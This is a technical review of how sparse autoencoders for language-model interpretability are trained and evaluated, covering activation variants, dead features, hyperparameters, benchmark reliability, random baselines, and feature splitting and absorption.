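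$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability density of the pre-activation. The first term is the reconstruction accuracy lost by switching off activations right at the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the penalty saved. If the saving is larger, the threshold rises. Training estimates this slope from inputs whose pre-activations lie within a narrow window around $\theta_i$. A window that is too narrow gives noisy estimates and one that is too wide gives biased estimates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a width of 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites after normalisation.

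### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

With an L1 or L0 penalty, the researcher sets $\lambda$ and finds out afterwards how many features are active. Reaching a particular L0 can take several runs. TopK removes this guesswork by keeping the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and setting the rest to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2.$$

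TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, so their feature activations don't shrink. However, they use as many features for a comma as for a word that carries the meaning of the whole sentence, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably suboptimal. They also found that TopK SAEs overfit to their $k$, so keeping many more features at test time than in training makes the reconstruction worse. Adding a second loss computed with $4k$ features, at one eighth of the weight, fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at $k$ itself.

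*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets the number of active features vary between tokens. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations in the whole batch. With 4,096 tokens and $k = 60$, it keeps 245,760 activations, and some tokens may get 20 of them while others get 150. This selection makes a token's active features depend on the other tokens in its batch, so a fixed threshold replaces it after training. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over several batches.

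### Matryoshka SAEs

The last fault concerns which features an SAE learns. A wide dictionary can save on active features by replacing a general feature with many specific ones, so a feature for words that start with S may fail to fire on some of those words. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counters this by training nested dictionaries of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ inside one SAE. Apart from any auxiliary terms, the loss is

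$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big\lVert x - \big(W_{\text{dec}}^{1:m_j}\, z_{1:m_j} + b_{\text{dec}}\big) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $1{:}m_j$ means the first $m_j$ features. If $m_1 = 2{,}048$, the first 2,048 features have to rebuild every input as well as they can by themselves, so they tend to stay general, and later features add detail. The method works with any of the activation rules, and researchers often combine it with BatchTopK. It reduces the problem without removing it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing in the loss ensures that the same useful features reappear in another run or at another sparsity level.

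### Which variant to use

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs and better than Gated SAEs at the same L0. JumpReLU also avoids the partial sort that TopK needs. BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but Lamsiyah and colleagues describe its results against JumpReLU as mixed.

One synthetic test gave the opposite result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used data built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%, although all four reconstructed the data about equally well. It isn't clear whether this result carries over to real activations.

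BatchTopK is a sensible default for a first dictionary because the researcher can set L0 directly and has no thresholds to train. Matryoshka training is worth adding when the dictionary is wide and the general features matter. A new SAE trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty is useful mainly as a baseline.

### Dead features

Some features stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses the same limit. A feature that never fires receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so that loss cannot update its weights. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. Most of their improvement came from copying the decoder into the encoder at the start of training and from an extra loss called AuxK.

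AuxK gives dead features a training signal. It takes the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, reconstructs it as $\hat{e}$ using only the dead features with the highest pre-activations (typically 512 of them), and adds $\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$ to the loss. This increases computation by about 10%. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also scales this term down when few features are dead.

Resampling is an older method for reviving dead features. The version in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) resets each dead feature towards the input with the largest reconstruction error in the current batch, and switches off if more than 80% of features are dead.

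It is better to prevent the problem where possible. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many features are dead before training begins. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector and $w$ a feature's encoder direction. With zero biases, the pre-activation is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu),$$

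and only the second term depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate starts at −10, and almost nothing in the input can bring it above zero. A feature with a weight of +0.01 is always on.

The share of features dead at the start of training depends on $\gamma = \lVert \mu \rVert / \lVert \sigma \rVert$, the size of the mean relative to the variation between tokens. For a ReLU SAE tested on 100,000 inputs, the predicted share is $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is essentially zero at $\gamma = 1$ and about 30% at $\gamma = 8$. TopK SAEs have more dead features, because the few features best aligned with the mean take up the $k$ places on every input.

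Subtracting the mean, or equivalently starting $b_{\text{dec}}$ at the centre of the activations as in step 4, solves this. On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of features were dead after training without centring, about 25% with AuxK alone, and almost none with centring. AuxK helps less when $\gamma$ is high because it also applies a ReLU, so it sends no gradient to a feature whose pre-activation is always negative.

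Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried, and centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia. Centring takes almost no extra computation, though, and $\gamma$ is quick to compute before training on an unfamiliar model. If many features are still dead after centring, the learning rate or the sparsity penalty may be too high. More rarely, the cause is that nearly all the variation lies along a few directions, and rescaling the directions to equal variance (whitening) then helps.

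### Width, sparsity, tokens and learning rate

A common width is 32 times the length of the activation vector. Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, as a share of the error from always predicting the mean. With 32 features active at a time, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,000 features and 0.30 for 17 million, with a limit of about 0.20 as width increases.

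Reconstruction is also a poor target by itself. An SAE with unlimited width and $k = 1$ could reconstruct every possible activation vector by giving each its own feature, which would explain nothing. Extra width can even make an SAE worse. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models. On attention outputs, SAEs with 65,000 features preserved the model's predictions less reliably than those with 16,000 at the same L0.

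The target L0 is harder to choose, because nobody knows how many concepts are present at a typical token. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that the wrong L0 makes the features themselves incorrect, as well as changing how many are active. It also reports that an L0 that is too high seems to harm JumpReLU less than BatchTopK, possibly because JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, while BatchTopK's single threshold can be too high for some features and too low for others. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made features harder to explain with simple token patterns but better at matching known concepts. Both trends broke down when L0 approached the length of the activation vector, where many features fire on a large share of tokens. The safest approach is to train at several values of L0 and check that the features behind a finding appear at more than one of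 them.

Wider dictionaries also need more data and lower learning rates. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as width to the power 0.6 or 0.65, and the largest learning rate that worked fell as one over the square root of width. Quadrupling the width therefore takes about 2.4 times as many tokens and half the learning rate. Recent projects with up to about 130,000 features use Adam or a close variant at $1 \times 10^{-4}$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$, often with a warm-up over the first 1,000 steps.

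| Setting | Symptoms when too low | Symptoms when too high |
|---|---|---|
| Width | High error; broad features that mix concepts | Dead features; many narrow variants of one concept |
| L0 | High error; unrelated or correlated concepts merged | Features that fire on a large share of tokens and resist labelling |
| Tokens | Loss still falling at the end; rare concepts missing | Wasted computation |
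| Learning rate | Loss falls slowly | Unstable loss; features die during training |
| L1 coefficient $\lambda$ | Too many active features | Shrinkage; dead features |

### Which text, and which coordinates

An SAE can only learn concepts that appear often enough in its training text. A concept that appears once in a million tokens has only about 500 examples in a run of 500 million. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, almost all the directions the SAEs recovered were common. A researcher studying something rare, such as a particular kind of deception, should therefore add text that contains it. Passages also need to be long enough for the behaviour to occur. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens of context and suspected that this was too short for the most interesting behaviour. More recent runs often use 512 or more.

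In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced a random 30% of tokens with "..." before running the language model, to break up words that usually occur together. With an L0 of 20 on Gemma-2-2B, a score for how well general features avoid being absorbed by specific ones rose from 90.8 to 94.6, while explained variance fell only from 53.5% to 53.1%. Classifiers built on the features also did 2.4 percentage points better on unfamiliar kinds of data. But at an L0 of 80, the score for avoiding absorption fell slightly. These dictionaries had only 4,096 features, so masking is worth trying in a very sparse SAE but isn't yet a standard step.

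The unembedding matrix amplifies some directions much more than others, which affects SAEs trained close to the model's output. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, training an SAE on logits weights an error in the first 10,000 times as heavily as an equal error in the second. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, tested whether to remove this scaling before training. Removing it raised recovery from 0.50 to 0.84 when they generated synthetic concepts in the unscaled space, but lowered recovery from 0.84 to 0.48 when they generated them in the scaled space.

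On three real language models, SAEs without the scaling reconstructed the underlying activations better in all 18 settings, while SAEs trained on logits reconstructed logits better in 17. Researchers should therefore keep the scaling when explaining the model's output scores and remove it when describing what the last layer represents. The result doesn't affect the usual advice for middle layers.

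### What a training run costs

Korznikov and colleagues describe a run that a single researcher could repeat. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features, 32 times the vector length, on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They used 500 million tokens from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, in passages of 512 tokens. The learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and the batch size was about 4,100, which gives roughly 122,000 updates. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. They trained at L0 values of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320, so the full set for one variant takes about two and a half days. Their code builds on the open-source library *dictionary_learning*.

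Larger projects use far more data:

| Project | Model and site | Features per dictionary | Training tokens | Reported hardware or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 73,728 | 500 million | 12 hours on one A100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, every layer, three sites | 16,000 and 65,000 | 5 billion | 14 H20 processors |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, residual stream, layers 0–8 | 65,000 | 9 billion | 14 H20 processors |
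| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, one layer | 16 million | 40 billion | 7% of features dead |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 34 million | not given here | about 12 million features alive |

The "millions" in the title of He and colleagues' paper is a total over many dictionaries of ordinary size. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so three sites per layer and two widths give nearly 7 million features at a single L0. Many of these probably repeat one another, since neighbouring layers of the residual stream hold much of the same information. The GPT-4 and Claude dictionaries put their millions of features at a single layer, which leaves more features for rare concepts but needs much more memory. Gao and colleagues had to split the GPT-4 dictionary into 512 parts. The 12-hour run is a reasonable place to start for a question about one behaviour in a small open model. A larger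 one makes sense only if the concept is missing and more examples of it in the training text don't help.

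## Measuring whether a trained dictionary is good

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real model, so researchers judge trained dictionaries by indirect measures. Some of these are stable and require little computation, but dictionaries made partly of random numbers also score well on most of them.

### Sparsity, explained variance and loss

The basic numbers are L0 and explained variance. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error from always predicting the mean activation vector $\bar{x}$:

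$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. Explained variance should be reported with the number of active features, because it is easy to raise by letting more features be active.

Papers calculate explained variance in different ways. Some code computes the ratio for each token and averages the ratios, which gives more weight to tokens close to the mean. Suppose one token has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The formula above gives 1 − 10.5/101 ≈ 0.90, while averaging the ratios gives 1 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70.

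Explained variance also weights errors in every direction of the activation vector equally, though a small error in one direction may change the model's output more than a large error in another. Researchers therefore also replace $x$ with its reconstruction in the model and measure how much the next-token loss rises. This loss is the average negative log probability the model gives to the correct next token. A rise of 0.1 means this probability falls by about 10% on a typical token.

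### Why "loss recovered" flatters a dictionary

Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ is the loss after setting the whole activation vector to zero. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model wrecks it, so $H_0$ is very high and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the normal loss is 2, the spliced loss is 3 and the zeroed loss is 13, the dictionary recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91%. But a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe loss of ability.

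Gao and colleagues proposed measuring a dictionary by how much training compute a model would need to reach the spliced loss. Their GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but splicing it in raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute.

The two measures differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute lowers a model's loss by 0.3. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.3 then cancels the benefit of 90% of the compute. If the model's loss is normally 2, and 13 with the activations zeroed, the same SAE still recovers 97% of the loss. Bushnaq argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that this scale misleads people outside the field, and guessed that most SAEs at the time left the model with 1–10% of its effective compute, or less. He also pointed out that raising the loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than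 raising it from 4.5 to 5.0.

The conversion requires a scaling curve, which relates loss to compute for similar models, and few researchers outside the large companies have a good one. One commenter on Bushnaq's post preferred the plain rise in loss for this reason, and added that an SAE could still be useful despite a large compute penalty. Papers should at least report all three losses so that readers can judge the damage.

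### Checking reconstruction against known directions

Good reconstruction is not enough, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. Researchers can test for this with synthetic activations, which they build by adding up known directions.

Explaining much of the variance doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true directions, even when its width and sparsity are right. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. The data had 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and each SAE had a matching 3,200 features and L0 of 20. In an easier version, where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance in that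 version, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

This test is harsh in one respect, because it has one active direction for every five dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* is less crowded, with about 34 of its 16,384 directions active at a time in 768 dimensions. It is also more realistic. About two thirds of its directions form trees, in which a specific concept such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is active. Some directions tend to occur together, and the directions' frequencies vary widely. Its recommended SAEs have only 4,096 features, because real models probably also hold more concepts than any dictionary has features.

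It scores a dictionary in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each feature $j$ with a different true direction $t_{m(j)}$, chooses the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over the $n$ pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \lvert d_j \cdot t_{m(j)} \rvert.$$

The F1 score measures whether each feature fires when its matching concept is present and stays off when it is absent. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores despite reconstructing poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed well but scored poorly. They used the small overlaps between directions to lower their error without learning the directions themselves.

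When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own training settings and a different recovery score, TopK ranked first and Matryoshka last, so the best architecture for recovering known directions is still in dispute. Both projects found that an SAE can explain most of the variance even when its features match the true directions poorly.

### What SAEBench tests

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight measures for SAEs trained on real models. It has become the standard test suite.

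| Measure | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Splice in the reconstruction and compare the loss with zero-ablation |
| Automated interpretation | Have a language model label a feature, then predict from the label which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Find the one to five features that best separate, say, French text from other text, and train a classifier on those alone |
| Absorption | Look for cases where a general feature fails to fire and a more specific one takes over |
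| RAVEL | Copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier for profession on data where profession and gender coincide, turn off the features most associated with gender, and see whether it gets better on balanced data |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Train a classifier for each of several professions, turn off the features that matter most to one, and check that the others still work |
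| Unlearning | Force features related to dangerous biology to negative values, and check that the model loses that knowledge and little else |

RAVEL's overall score is the average of two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK ones but came first on five of the eight measures. Many scores also depend strongly on L0, so comparing SAEs at a single sparsity level can make a difference in sparsity look like a difference in quality. The researchers recommend training each type at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, and advise against combining the measures into one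 score because the choice of weights would be arbitrary.

### Auditing the benchmark

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six measures of overall quality. One was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes its classifiers more carefully. Chanin checked whether a measure gives the same score when repeated, improves as an SAE trains, and agrees with the ground truth on synthetic data.

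To measure noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. To see the effect of training, he trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. The table gives the results for some of the settings.

| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation $s$ | Minimum reliable difference | During training |
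|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | Improves |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | Improves |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 | Improves |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | Improves |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | Improves |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | Worsens for both BatchTopK SAEs |
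| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | Worsens for all four SAEs |

The synthetic test makes it less likely that longer training really makes an SAE worse at what SCR and TPP measure. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data and ranked them by MCC and by synthetic versions of the benchmark's measures. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between the MCC and sparse probing rankings was between 0.48 and 0.87 in nearly every setting that involved directions the dictionary was wide enough to learn. For TPP with 10 features removed, the correlation with MCC was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 features removed but −0.64 with 500, so dictionaries with higher MCC tended to score lower when 500 were removed. Even with 10 removed, a perfect dictionary built from the true directions scored lower on SCR than 11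 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. This weakens the earlier case for Matryoshka SAEs, which came first on five measures, including these two.

He found sae-probes the most reliable of the six. It separated the four large training runs well, with differences between SAEs about five to seven times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints. The ratio was 14 for explained variance and only 1.8 for automated interpretation. Sparse probing also has a ceiling. In the synthetic test with 16 features, nearly every SAE identified single directions with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

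### Using the minimum reliable differences

The minimum reliable difference is the smallest gap between two SAEs that evaluation noise is unlikely to explain, when each has been scored once. For a 95% test it is

$$\Delta^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

The limit includes a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ because both scores are noisy. The factor $t_{0.025,4} \approx 2.78$ replaces the usual 1.96 because Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs. If two SAEs score 0.800 and 0.805 on sae-probes with five features, the gap of 0.005 is below the limit of 0.008, so there is no good evidence that either is better. A gap of 0.02 would be well above the limit.

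Repeating the evaluation lowers the limit. With $S$ runs for each SAE, it becomes $t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$, which is about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. (Chanin gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which do not follow from his formula.) For automated interpretation, five runs would reduce the limit from 0.016 to about 0.006. The noise varied by up to a factor of two among the four published SAEs that Chanin tested, so a close comparison requires a new estimate of $s$.

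These limits can show that two particular SAEs score differently, but not that one training method is better, because training the same method again with another seed gives a different SAE. Chanin trained four slightly different kinds of Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four kinds, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On many of the others, including SCR with 10 features removed, a different kind scored best with each seed. Researchers therefore need to train a method several times with different seeds before claiming it is an improvement.

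Trying many variants makes the problem worse, since about one in twenty comparisons between equally good SAEs will exceed a 95% limit by chance. A commenter on *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* raised this concern about AI agents, which can test far more ideas than a person and may select variants that scored well by chance. A final comparison on data not used in the search is a good safeguard.

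### Dictionaries that are partly random

A measure can be stable and improve with training but still be easy to score well on. Chanin ran two controls on a published Gemma-2-2B SAE with 16,000 features. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions, so that every feature had the wrong one. The other used random weights, with a threshold chosen to give the same L0 as the published SAE.

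| Dictionary | sae-probes | Automated interpretation | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, decoder shuffled | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to sae-probes or automated interpretation, because both depend only on when features fire. A high score on either therefore gives no evidence about decoder directions, which matter most for steering. A score of 0.75 on sae-probes is also close to what the random dictionary gets.

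Korznikov and colleagues went further and trained dictionaries with some of their weights held at or near random values. They used three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the encoder and biases.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

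The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing uses one feature, and the editing score is from RAVEL.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

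For each measure, the paper's summary compares the best partly random dictionary with the fully trained one. The scores were 0.87 and 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. No single partly random dictionary achieved all three scores. The one with a frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but was far behind on editing, while the one with a soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

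Full training usually helped. Across two models, three layers and two architectures, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, about what an edit with no effect would get, so those results provide little evidence about whether full training helps. TopK's advantage on synthetic data disappeared on real activations, where its partly random versions were again competitive.

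Partly random dictionaries can still learn a lot. The frozen and soft-frozen decoders are both paired with fully trained encoders, and probing depends only on the encoder, so a good probing score from them is not very surprising. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a fair amount itself, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the constraint almost certainly prevents any feature from matching a given concept exactly, but features can still be very similar to it.

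The result for the dictionary with a frozen encoder is harder to dismiss, because random directions determine what each of its features responds to. Its probing score of 0.64 is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of random features, some will track any given concept by chance. About 30% of this dictionary's features also scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation.

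### SAEs trained on untrained models

Another way to test the measures is to randomise the language model instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and on the models as they were before training. Neither group had learned to predict text. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector in place of each token, so that the input had no consistent meaning.

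A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE and tried to predict where they fired. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained one-layer models from random ones by their interpretability scores. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered is meaningless in this comparison because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

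Much of this may be due to language itself. Each token appears in a small share of positions, and a random network gives it a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE trained on that network can still learn an easily labelled feature for "cat". Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in randomised models. This measure distinguishes trained from randomised models, which the average interpretability score does not, though a wide spread is only a rough sign of abstraction.

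These experiments rule out the common argument that a dictionary must have found the model's real concepts because its average scores are high. They do not show that features from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim this, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not of SAEs as such. An average over random features is also little evidence about any one feature. For example, Bricken and colleagues tested the Arabic feature in their one-layer model directly, so a high average score for a random baseline does not undermine their evidence for it.

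### An acceptance checklist

1. Measure L0, explained variance and the share of dead features on fresh text similar to the text under study.
2. Splice in the reconstruction and report the normal, spliced and zero-ablated losses. Convert the damage to training compute if a scaling curve is available, and read some of the spliced model's output to see what it gets wrong.
3. Run sae-probes to test the encoder and RAVEL to test the decoder as well. SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B. Leave out SCR and TPP.
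4. When comparing SAEs, use several values of L0 and ignore gaps below the minimum reliable difference. To compare training methods, train each with at least three seeds.
5. Train the three frozen baselines on the same data with the same settings, and report the gap on each measure separately. For a published SAE, where retraining may cost too much, use a shuffled decoder and a random dictionary with the same L0.
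6. If the argument depends on interpretability scores, also train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model.
7. Test the particular features that the conclusion depends on, however good the averages are.

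## Features that split, absorb one another or change with the random seed

A dictionary with good average scores can still contain a feature that fails to fire on some cases its label covers, or one that a second training run would not produce. Researchers have traced several of these faults to the training loss, but they disagree about whether larger dictionaries would remove them.

### Splitting

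When researchers train a wider dictionary on the same activations, several narrow features often replace one broad feature. Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. A single feature adds the same vector to the reconstruction of every base64 token, varying only in strength. Separate features for letters and digits fit their own tokens more closely, and only one has to be active at a time, so the error falls while L0 stays the same.

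Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a mild case of splitting in Gemma Scope, Google's earlier collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One feature fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Both features are valid, but a researcher who finds only one will miss many of the words that start with the letter. To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split.

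Splitting can also produce features that combine simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active, while nine features for the combinations, such as "blue square", need only one active. Training for sparsity therefore favours the nine if the dictionary is wide enough, although they add no information to the six.

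Splitting can also make it hard to compare prompts. If several narrow features promote the same word in different contexts, a feature found on one prompt may be missing on the next, so it is risky to treat that feature as the model's general mechanism for producing the word. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features into one box when they draw simplified attribution graphs.

### Absorption

In absorption, a general feature stops firing on particular cases because a more specific feature also represents the general property in those cases. Chanin and colleagues found a feature at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on the token "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as the main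 feature's, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed the component, turning off the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

The sparsity objective favours this arrangement. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". The activation vector is $s$ on other S words and $s + t$ on "short". Consider two features with these encoder and decoder directions:

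$$w_1 = s - \delta t, \quad d_1 = s, \qquad\qquad w_2 = t, \quad d_2 = t + \delta s,$$

where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", the first feature's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the second's is 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (t + \delta s) = s + t,$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty is not the same for every $\delta$:

| Input | No absorption | Full absorption |
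|---|---|---|
| Other S words | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| "short" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

If other S words make up 5% of tokens and "short" 1%, the average penalty falls from 0.07 to 0.06. This calculation allows $d_2$ to be longer than 1. If training holds it at length 1, as in the usual loop, the second activation has to rise to $\sqrt{2}$, but the total of 1.41 is still less than 2. A TopK SAE has no penalty to reduce, but it can use the freed slot for another feature.

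Real concepts vary in strength, so absorption can be partial. In a toy model where the general concept's strength varied slightly, its feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the specific concept was also present, and switched off when the general concept was weaker than usual.

The test for absorption requires a concept with known labels, such as first letters:

1. Train a probe, a linear classifier on the activation vectors, to recognise the concept.
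2. Find the feature that best tracks the concept, along with any others that it has split into.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
4. For each of these tokens, estimate how much turning off each active feature would lower the logit of the correct letter relative to the others.
5. Count an absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

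The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The rate is probably an underestimate, because the test misses cases where several features share the absorbed concept or the main feature fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved information about the first letter to another token.

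### Hedging

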